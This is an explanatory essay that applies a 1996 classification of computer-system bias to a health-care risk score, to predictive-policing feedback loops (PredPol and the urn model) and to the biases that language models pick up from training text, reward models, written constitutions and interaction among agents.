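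The nearest subtype in the 1996 paper is the formalization of human constructs, which includes assigning numbers to qualities. It covers part of the case, since the risk score used cost as a measure of need. But in the paper's plea-bargaining example, the harm comes from reducing human judgement to rules at all. Using a different number removed much of the risk score's bias, so the problem was more the choice of number than the use of one. The subtype also does not explain why the score disadvantaged Black patients in particular, which depends on how society distributed the spending.

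Each source has its own remedy. Developers can change a target fairly quickly but cannot shorten Denise's journey to the clinic. A new target may get her a nurse, but patients who remain below the cut-off will still receive less care than equally ill people elsewhere.

### What a reviewer could have seen

Friedman and Nissenbaum claim that preexisting and technical bias can almost always be identified when a system is created. Here, a reviewer could have predicted the direction of the bias without inspecting the model's parameters. Developers must specify a learned system's target before training it, so they knew from the start that the model would predict cost. Researchers had also known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a design-stage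 question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Anyone who put that question to a person familiar with the research would probably have found the problem.

The usual tests would not have led a reviewer to question the use of cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools in 2016, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. The assumption that cost could stand in for illness was easy to overlook because the whole industry shared it.

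To measure the bias, a reviewer would have needed evidence about illness as well as cost. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), which audits the same score on public synthetic data, also has to treat it as a prediction of illness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detailed assessments of health needs are possible but that practical barriers prevent their collection. Assessing every patient would be expensive, but a health system could have clinicians assess a random sample from each group, without seeing the scores, and check whether patients with equal scores had equal needs.

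## Predictive policing and data shaped by its own predictions

Developers trained the health-care score on past spending. Some police forces have used programs whose predictions also change the data they later learn from, which is called a feedback loop. Such a program predicts where crime will occur, and the police send patrols there. The crimes those patrols find then enter the records used for the next predictions.

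### Crime as an aftershock

The best-known program of this kind, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration around 2010 between the Los Angeles Police Department and the University of California, Los Angeles. It divides a city into boxes 500 feet (about 150 metres) square and uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. The method comes from the study of earthquakes. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), research had shown that some property crimes lead to similar ones nearby soon afterwards, either because the same group returns or because the place remains an easy target.

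Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, gives the formula for the predicted rate of crime in a box at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's usual rate, and the sum has one term for each past crime, with tᵢ the time it happened. Each crime immediately raises the predicted rate by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The program estimates μ, θ and ω from past records. On every shift, officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest predicted rates and patrol them between calls.

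The formula treats all records alike, whether a resident reported the crime or an officer discovered it on patrol. Residents can report a crime from anywhere in the city, but officers discover crimes only where they go.

### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published method to drug-crime records from the police in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matched the city's demographics.

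Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in the neighbourhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard as elsewhere. Most residents of both areas were non-white and had low incomes.

Lum and Isaac then ran the method for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent police to each part of the city. It would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. This run had no feedback, so it shows only that the program would have copied a pattern already in the records. In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the program sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The program's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already chosen. Lum and Isaac concluded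 that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

One objection is that the survey was national and the estimates placed drug users at home, which may not be where they buy or use drugs. The researchers replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 per cent of the incidents concerned possession, and that the feedback result did not depend on the estimates of drug use. That is correct, but the result does depend on the 20 per cent figure, which they assumed.

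### An urn with two colours

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how the loop works. Its simplest model has one officer, two districts, A and B, and an urn containing red balls for A and black balls for B.

1. Each day, the police draw a ball at random and put it back. Its colour determines which district the officer visits.
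2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If she finds one, the police add another ball of the same colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The balls represent crime records, so police patrol each district in proportion to the crimes they have already discovered there. Crime in the district the officer does not visit adds no balls.

Suppose that both districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first four discoveries might go like this:

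| Discovery | Balls before (A, B) | Chance that it comes from A | Where it comes from | Balls after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2 | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2/3 | A | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 3/4 | B | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 3/5 | A | 4, 2 |

District A now has two-thirds of the balls by luck, and nothing pulls the split back towards half. The next discovery is twice as likely to come from A as from B, so A's expected share stays at two-thirds. Each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before, so the split gradually settles. When each district starts with one ball, every final split is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one of two identical districts will permanently receive more than three-quarters of the patrols.

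A real police force starts with many more records, so the outcome depends less on luck and more on those records. Two Oakland districts in the study had 609 and 379 past incidents. If their true crime rates had been equal, the urn model would have kept sending about 62 per cent of patrols to the first.

Now suppose the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues consider it ideal to allocate patrols in proportion to crime, which would give B 52.4 per cent of them. The table shows what happens instead.

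| B's share of patrols | B's expected share of new discoveries |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |

B's share of discoveries is always larger than its share of patrols, because the officer goes there more often and also finds more on each visit. Its share of patrols therefore passes the correct figure and keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all the patrols go to B.

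The drift can be very slow. If the urn started with 100 balls of each colour and random variation averaged out, B would need about 14,000 discoveries to reach 60 per cent. But PredPol gives more weight to recent crimes, and discounting old records speeds up the drift because each new ball then counts for more. When Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day and used estimated drug crime for the two Oakland districts, the one with more crime ended up with nearly all the patrols within 1,000 simulated days, although its correct share was 56.7 per cent.

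Reports from residents limit the feedback loop because they come from both districts wherever the officer goes. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, which is still wrong but far less so than without the reports.

### Discounting what patrols find

Suppose the officer spends 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and finds a crime every tenth day in each. The records will then list nine crimes in A and one in B. Ensign and colleagues propose that the police discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to its district's share of patrols. On average, the police would keep a tenth of A's nine records and nine-tenths of B's one, which is 0.9 from each district. They would keep all the reported crimes, because those records don't come from patrols.

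A police force could make this correction without changing the program. In one-year simulations of PredPol, the corrected predictions were noisy but stayed near the right split, while the uncorrected predictions varied greatly from run to run.

The correction assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much crime occurs. If officers search more people on each visit to A, they will record more crime per visit, and the correction will not remove the excess because it adjusts only for the number of visits. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail in such cases.

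Using only reported crimes would break this loop but could leave another bias. In a simulation based on Bogotá, Akpinar and colleagues found that programs predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims were less likely to report crimes, whatever the true crime rate. Residents there could miss out on protection, whereas residents of West Oakland risked too much police attention.

### Evidence from real patrols

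PredPol's defenders could reply that the Oakland simulation used the wrong data. According to the National Academies, PredPol did not use arrest records, and police forces mostly applied it to crimes that victims report.

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, examined a trial of predictive policing in three divisions of the Los Angeles police from 2011 to 2013. The program predicted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day, officers received at random either the program's map or one drawn by a human analyst. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the program's days and the analyst's days. Arrests inside the predicted boxes roughly doubled on the program's days, but so did recorded crime, and arrests per crime did not rise.

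The trial is good evidence that the program did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but it does not show that either was fair. It could not have revealed a feedback loop, because days using the program's maps alternated at random with days using the analysts' maps, so any gradual distortion of the records would have affected both. Several researchers who wrote the trial's first report had a financial stake in PredPol, according to the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

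In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime maps. The old version kept running in the background, so Jabri could measure the patrols' effects by comparing boxes that officers had received with similar ones that they never saw. Patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, and weaker evidence suggested that they increased recorded traffic incidents. Racial disparities in arrests also grew. For serious violent crime, this was because arrests of white people fell.

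These results suggest that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. If patrols deter burglars, residents report fewer burglaries, so the box's score falls and the patrols move elsewhere. But patrols can also lead officers to record more minor offences, and if the program counts these, the score rises and the patrols return. Lum and Isaac's simulation therefore gives a reasonable warning about predicting drug crime, but it is a poor guide to what happens with burglary.

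The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported that PredPol was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer white residents and more Black and Latino residents. The finding doesn't show how much of this pattern came from differences in crime, differences in reporting or earlier policing.

### After PredPol

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that less than 1 per cent of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, were right. Some failure is inevitable when predicting crime in such small boxes on a map, so comparing the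 predictions with an analyst's map would have been more informative.

Predictive policing continues. The R Street Institute reported in 2026 that SoundThinking, a police technology company, had taken over Geolitica's clients and made prediction part of a wider set of products. Outsiders may find it harder to study a feedback loop in such a set than in a separate program with a published formula.

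*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with a method such programs replaced, ordinary hot-spot mapping, which sends officers to places where past crimes cluster. The study used real crime records to simulate 300 days of policing in Baltimore, in eight settings with different numbers of officers, types of crime and assumptions about reporting. Crimes that the simulated officers detected went into the next day's data.

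Police detected more crime with PredPol than with the mapping methods in seven of the eight settings. In six, PredPol also had the smallest average gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But under PredPol, police became more unequally distributed among neighbourhoods over time in all eight settings. The same happened in six settings with maps based on the past month and in three with maps based on a longer history. An analyst with a map can therefore create a feedback loop too, and a program that is fairer at first may not remain so.

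When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, it tended to shift police towards Black neighbourhoods, as the Oakland study would suggest, but when it used all crimes, it mostly shifted them towards white ones. The drift sometimes slowed or reversed as the real pattern of crime changed, which cannot happen in an urn model with fixed crime rates. Semsar and colleagues treated the police database as a complete record of crime and assumed that patrols deterred nobody, so their results are a better guide to how the methods differ than to what would happen in Baltimore.

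*FairSense* (2025) describes a more general way to simulate learned systems over time, with predictive policing as one of its cases. It measures how much inequality in policing between districts grows during a simulation, growth that a single test before release would not detect.

### Emergent bias when a system retrains

In *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018), Dobbe, Dean and colleagues thought that research on fairness in machine learning had paid too much attention to preexisting bias in training data. They reinterpreted the other two kinds of bias in the 1996 classification, technical and emergent.

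One view treats technical bias as a problem of knowledge, because developers have to decide how to represent the world and what justifies that representation. Bias can enter through the way they measure things, the model they choose, the label it learns to predict, and the errors they try hardest to avoid. For example, arrests are a biased label for crime, just as cost was a biased label for illness in the health-care score.

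They attribute emergent bias to feedback over time. A police department patrols a city, observes the results and updates its model, and bias can build up as the cycle repeats.

These readings suit learned systems well but do not cover everything in the 1996 paper. An organ database that shows only a few names per screen can be unfair even if it represents every patient correctly. A cash machine in a neighbourhood where few people can read shows emergent bias without any feedback. Dobbe and colleagues quote Friedman's description of emergent bias, which mentions changes in knowledge, users and values, so they probably meant to extend the category rather than replace it.

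The extension is needed because the 1996 examples mostly involve a finished design and a world that later changed, as when more medical graduates married each other. In the second Oakland simulation, drug use and the program's users stayed the same, but the program changed the police records, and each update fed those records back into it. New information would have corrected the bias of the 1996 paper's AIDS program, whose advice had become outdated, but it makes the bias in the Oakland simulation worse.

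Ensign and colleagues deduced this emergent bias from the rule for sending out patrols. A reviewer could have done the same before any officer used the system's predictions.

Bias is harder to detect when a program's predictions shape its own data, because the usual test compares predictions with later records. Once every patrol in the urn model goes to district B, every discovered crime is in B, and the predictions look perfect. A useful test needs evidence that the program did not influence, such as a survey of victims. The police could also choose some patrols at random. In the urn model, an officer who visited both districts equally often would eventually learn their true crime rates, although she would sometimes visit places where the program expected little crime.

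## Language models: values learned from text and human ratings

PredPol had a single task and a published formula. A language model, the kind of learned system behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can draft a letter, mark an essay or compare two job applicants without anyone writing rules for how to do so. It learns how to respond from the text it is trained to predict, from ratings of its answers and, increasingly, from a document in which its developer describes how it should behave.

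### Predicting text

Developers first collect an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers call the result a base model.

Suppose that "she" follows "the nurse said that" nine times out of ten in the training data. A model predicts this text best by giving "she" a probability of 0.9, so training would push a model that treated "he" and "she" alike towards the stereotype. The prediction has no statistical bias, but a program that used the same association to recommend careers could well be biased in the 1996 sense.

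Real text contains many patterns of this kind. *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep* cites studies that found that words for women occur more often near words about nursing, and words for men near words about doctors. African-American names occur near negative words more often than European-American names do. Some of the same patterns appear in children's books and television programmes.

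Developers choose and filter the text, but the associations in it come from millions of writers, most of whom did not know that a model would learn from it. The bias that enters here is therefore mainly preexisting and societal. Technical bias can also enter, for instance if developers collect whatever is easiest to download and some groups write little online. Waters and Honenberger note that web text over-represents certain languages, cultures and perspectives, and that its size makes such imbalances hard to measure. A data statement can describe the speakers in a modest collection of recordings, but hardly everyone who has written on the web. Developers also cannot simply remove every imbalance, because a model works by learning which words tend to occur together.

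### Learning from ratings

A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers therefore ask people, or sometimes another model, to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. They often use these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives a score r(x, y) to any answer y to a prompt x. Further training makes answers with high scores more likely, while a penalty keeps the language model from changing too much.

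Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this training approximates:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Here π₀ is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and π is the probability after training. The number β sets how much the scores matter, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks for a story about a surgeon, and the original model makes the surgeon a man 80 per cent of the time. If the reward model gives both versions the same score, that share does not change. If stories about a woman score 1 point higher and β is 1, their weight rises from 0.2 to about 0.54, against 0.8 for stories about a man, so they make up about 40 per cent of the stories. A lead of about 1.4 points would bring them to half. The ratings adjust the original model's tendencies but do not replace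 them, and a tendency that raters never notice can remain unchanged.

Developers choose the raters who judge which answer is better, the instructions they get and the prompts they see. Raters can add their own preexisting biases. Reducing their judgements to a single score is an example of what Friedman and Nissenbaum call the formalization of human constructs. It may introduce technical bias if it overrides the views of a minority of raters.

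Further training of a base model seems to reduce some biases. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models clearly favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the models with further training did so.

### Love and freedom

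The reward model can also bring in values that did not come from the raters. Developers usually build it by retraining an existing language model, which already has biases. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Using prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a possible reply. In an earlier study, a reward model based on Gemma had scored versions of "Love" highest, while one based on Llama had favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

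The new study found a similar pattern across 54 versions of the prompt. Reward models based on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those based on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed.

To rule out other explanations, the researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same ratings and settings for both. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs, mitigating the difference took about 100,000 comparisons or more. But two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team's method was designed to preserve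 more of the original model.

This is good evidence that human ratings are not the only source of a reward model's values. A developer may choose Llama for its speed or licence and also get a preference for "Freedom". The preference arises in a way that resembles technical bias, but by the 1996 definition it is only a slant, because ranking "Freedom" above "Love" is not unfair to anybody. It could become a bias if an employer used such a model to rank application letters, and applicants from one culture wrote more about their families and less about their own successes.

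### Training towards a written statement

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic intends Claude to have, and lists several Claude models among its contributors. The company's first constitution, from 2023, drew on sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*.

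Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its published constitution to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. A model might, for example, write conversations that illustrate a principle, or judge which of two answers fits it better. The company's staff set the standard, and a model applies it to far more cases than people could read.

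OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company describes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI revised it partly in response to outside feedback, according to the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* explains that OpenAI's own rules take priority, followed by the instructions of developers who build products on the model, and then those of users.

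Preexisting bias can therefore come from the document's writers, whose assumptions may look like common sense to colleagues who share them. It can also enter later, if a lender building on the model instructs it to mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods and OpenAI's rules fail to prevent this. Technical bias could arise where the document is vague and the training procedure resolves the ambiguity in a way that disadvantages some group.

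### Passing one test and failing another

A model can learn to reject stereotypes when asked about them and still follow them elsewhere. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with existing tests of bias, which OpenAI's GPT-4 passed. One question was which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. When the text gave too little information to answer questions like this, GPT-4 correctly said so 98 per cent of the time.

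The researchers then adapted a psychological test that measures how readily people associate groups with ideas. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or labels after each. In one run, GPT-4 labeled 14 school subjects "boy" or "girl". It gave "girl" to five of the seven arts and humanities subjects and "boy" to five of the seven sciences. The score is the share of "girl" labels that went to the humanities plus the share of "boy" labels that went to the sciences, minus 1. For this run, it is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. The score is 1 for a perfectly stereotyped list and 0 for an even one.

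Bai and colleagues used 33,600 prompts to test eight models on 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. On average, the models showed bias on 19 of them.

The researchers also tested decisions, because labelling a word does not itself harm anyone. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then recommended which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend higher-status jobs for applicants with Caucasian names than for applicants with Black, Hispanic, Asian or Arabic names. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high for each one-unit increase in the word score.

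Bai and colleagues acknowledge that deliberately making the two tasks similar probably strengthened this link. Still, recommending a lower-status job because of a name fits the 1996 definition far better than a word list does. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time. Bai and colleagues suggest that ratings may contribute to this difference, because raters also compare two things at once.

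Later studies found that the problem persisted as models improved. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports that larger models with more training data show less bias on direct questions but more on indirect ones. In 12,000 runs on medical topics, *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found an average bias score of 0.38. The large models DeepSeek-Chat and ChatGPT-4o scored 0.47 and 0.45, while the very small Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.22. Larger models may have learned society's associations more thoroughly. But a small model that misunderstands the task and answers at random will also score close to 0, so a low score does not necessarily indicate fairness.

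In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes to see whether models show less implicit bias when they write out intermediate steps before answering.

| Models | Average score without reasoning | Average score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
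| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The reductions for OpenAI and Claude are large, but the OpenAI figures come from two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole change. The differences for Gemini and Llama are not statistically significant.

Reasoning most reduced the association between race and guilt, a notorious stereotype. It had almost no effect for words about skin tone, such as "dark" and "light", which have many other meanings, and it did not reduce associations unrelated to people. Reasoning therefore probably helps a model recognise a familiar stereotype and respond as it was trained to, without removing the association itself. Groups whose stereotypes are less well known might benefit less.

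### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

Other researchers have tried to measure what models value. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described pairs of outcomes to 23 models, which had to answer "A" or "B" to say which they would prefer. The researchers repeated each question with the options in the opposite order. They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would explain the answers. If x and y have average utilities μ(x) and μ(y), with variances σ²(x) and σ²(y), the probability of choosing x is

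P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula fitted the answers of larger models better, which means that their choices were more consistent. The largest models hardly ever preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

The researchers used the same method to compare lives in different countries. For each country, they fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives. If two countries have the same *a* but *b* is higher for one of them by *a* ln 10, then one life in that country has the same utility as ten in the other. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

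Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the text used in training is an important cause, because the utilities of larger models resemble one another across companies. They also proposed replacing a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced political bias in a trial, but the trial used simulated citizens based on US census data, so it doesn't show what a real assembly would choose.

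A hospital that allocated ambulances at GPT-4o's exchange rate would clearly be using a biased system, but it is hard to know whether the rate affects the model's behaviour outside the test. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found significant limitations in survey-style tests of models' cultural values. They criticised the tests for assuming that results are stable, that answers on a few issues predict answers on others, and that prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture.

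Requiring a model to answer "A" or "B" can make near-indifference look like a firm preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Each model gave one of these neutral answers in between 48.2 and 100 per cent of comparisons.

Some of the measured preferences may still be real. When Mahajan and colleagues ranked values using only the comparisons in which models expressed a preference, the rankings generally matched forced choices in realistic dilemmas more closely. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when models could also give neutral answers to the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below.

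### Preferences without effort

A more direct test is whether a model works harder for an outcome it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first measured each model's preferences much as Mazeika's team had, and the fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the choices they had set aside for checking.

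Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving lives in a particular country, if the entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in the promised outcome, which the model had ranked high in one prompt and low in the other. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, judged which piece of writing was better. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality.

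| What the first prompt had, compared with the second | How often its result won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well instead of none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The result for the models' own preferences, based on 8,400 pairs, is statistically indistinguishable from chance. This is strong evidence that these models do not generally pursue the rankings as goals.

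It is weaker evidence about bias, because the 1996 definition does not require a motive, and the loan program that marked down ethnic surnames had no motive either. When a model recommends one applicant over another, any discrimination lies in the recommendation, however much effort went into the wording. Zhou and Ackerman cite another 2026 study, by Slama and colleagues, in which models' advice about donations followed their measured preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A charity that asks a model where to send its money therefore has more reason to worry about the exchange rates than someone who asks for a translation.

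### A bias that appears in a group

Many products now combine several models, or several copies of one model, that exchange messages. Such a group can develop a preference that tests of a single copy do not reveal. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this with a simple game played by 24 copies of the same language model.

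1. In each round, the computer pairs two agents at random, and each picks a letter from the same list of ten.
2. If the letters match, both agents gain points. Otherwise both lose points.
3. Each agent has a record of its last five rounds, but its instructions do not mention that it belongs to a larger group.

With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round. The researchers shuffled the list every time, so position could not explain the choice. Over many games, some letters won much more often than others, whereas each would have won about equally often if the agents had treated them all alike.

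Agents from two of the models, both in the Llama 3 family, already favoured some letters in their first choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference among the ten letters when their records were empty, but their groups also favoured some letters. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues studied games with only two letters. In one, an agent that had failed to match in both its earlier rounds chose M with probability 0.848. When the researchers swapped the letters in its record, it chose Q with probability only 0.451. Such differences made M more common, so agents met it more often and became still more likely to choose it.

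This resembles the urn model of policing, where early discoveries attract more patrols, except that the urn model favours neither of two identical districts over many runs. It also shows that each agent responded unevenly to certain histories, a bias that a test with an empty record could not detect.

A group of agents that picks the letter M more often than other letters harms nobody, so this is not a bias in the 1996 sense. A similar pattern could be a bias if the agents were choosing suppliers for a city and settled on the same few firms for no good reason. Testing one agent on one purchase might not reveal the problem.

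### Three meanings of "emergent"

Researchers use the word "emergent" for different things in these studies:

- Friedman and Nissenbaum call a bias emergent when it arises in *use*, because knowledge, users or values differ from what the designers assumed.
- Ashery and colleagues mean that a pattern arises from *interaction* among agents, although none of them shows it when tested alone.
- Mazeika and colleagues mean that values arise in *training*, although nobody specified them.

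GPT-4o's exchange rate between lives is emergent in Mazeika's sense. But if it comes from the text OpenAI trained the model on, it would be preexisting under the 1996 classification, because it comes from society and was present before the first customer used the model. The letter game involves no change in users or values, and a developer could run it before releasing a product. The group's preference would therefore be emergent in the 1996 sense only if someone connected agents in a way their designers had not expected.

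Confusing these meanings can lead developers to the wrong remedy. Monitoring customers will do little to fix a bias learned from web text, and changing the training data may not help when a model suits its original users but not its new ones.

Some biases that arise in training have no obvious source in society. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between comparable items, such as goods for sale, one described by a person and the other by a language model. On average, the models chose the item with the machine-written description more often than people did. If companies used such models to buy goods or select academic papers, people who write without AI could lose out. They hardly existed as a group before the technology, so "preexisting" is a poor label for this bias. "Technical" fits better if the cause is that models give high scores to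 text like their own, but the experiment does not establish this.

### No rule to read and no single user

Friedman and Nissenbaum claimed that reviewers can almost always identify preexisting and technical bias when a system is created or first used. An investigator at St George's could look up how many points the program deducted for a foreign name, but a reviewer can't do that with a language model. She can change a name in a prompt and compare the answers, but each comparison tests only one way of asking. GPT-4 looked fair when asked about one person and less fair when it had to choose between two. A reviewer therefore has to guess which situations will reveal a bias.

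Emergent bias is also hard to identify in a chatbot for the general public, because identifying it means comparing a system's actual users with its intended users, who in this case include nearly everyone. By the reasoning that made the American voting cards a case of technical bias, a chatbot that serves people with little schooling badly is technically biased from the start, because they were always among its intended users. Yet no developer can examine every setting in which people will use a model that can help with both schoolwork and recruitment.

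The classification is easier to apply to a particular product than to the model itself. Suppose a clinic builds an appointment service on a general-purpose model by giving it instructions and connecting it to a calendar. The clinic knows its patients, so it can say whom the service suits. If it later extends the service to patients who speak another language, and they get worse appointments, the bias is emergent in Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 sense. Classifying bias by product fits their view that bias belongs to a system in use, but it leaves much of the checking to the clinic, which chose neither the training data nor the raters and usually cannot examine either.

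A written statement of values influences a language model's behaviour but does not determine it. By contrast, if a programmer wrote a prejudiced specification into code, the program would follow it every time. Anthropic concedes in *Claude's New Constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), the company replaced an earlier version of the constitution partly because Claude had trouble applying its guidelines to new situations.

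The documents can also contradict themselves. Mahajan and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Zhang and colleagues wrote scenarios that set one principle against another. The scenarios exposed contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications. Even models trained to follow the same specification behaved differently, so no one could have predicted what each model would do from the specification alone.

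### What inspection is still possible

A fair defence of written specifications is that they give outsiders something to examine. Anyone can read Claude's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, object to a passage and compare a model's behaviour with it, whereas applicants to St George's had no way to read a description of its program's intended values. OpenAI has also begun to measure how closely its models follow the Model Spec.

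There is also independent evidence that the model was trained on Anthropic's text. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values before the company had published it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was used to train Claude. However, a model that can recite a text may not act on it. A public document will also list only the values its writers are willing to acknowledge, which would not include an exchange rate between Japanese and American lives.

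Researchers can look for such values inside the model. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple programs to predict a model's utilities from the numbers it computes while processing a description. For larger models, the predictions nearly matched the utilities inferred from the models' choices. Christian and colleagues traced the reward models' preference for "Love" or "Freedom" back to the probabilities in the original base models, which showed that the preference existed before anyone had collected a rating.

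Examining a model's internal processing can also correct a mistaken explanation of its bias. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues found that training meant to make models behave acceptably increased their bias on word-association tests. When a text was ambiguous about race, models with this training failed to represent race in the early steps of their processing, unlike models without it, so the safeguards they had learned were probably not triggered. Suppressing the concept of race further might make the bias worse, much as leaving race out of the health-care score did not make it fair. The finding may also help explain why reasoning reduced bias in some of Apsel and Jones's tests, since reasoning gives a model another chance to detect that a question concerns race.

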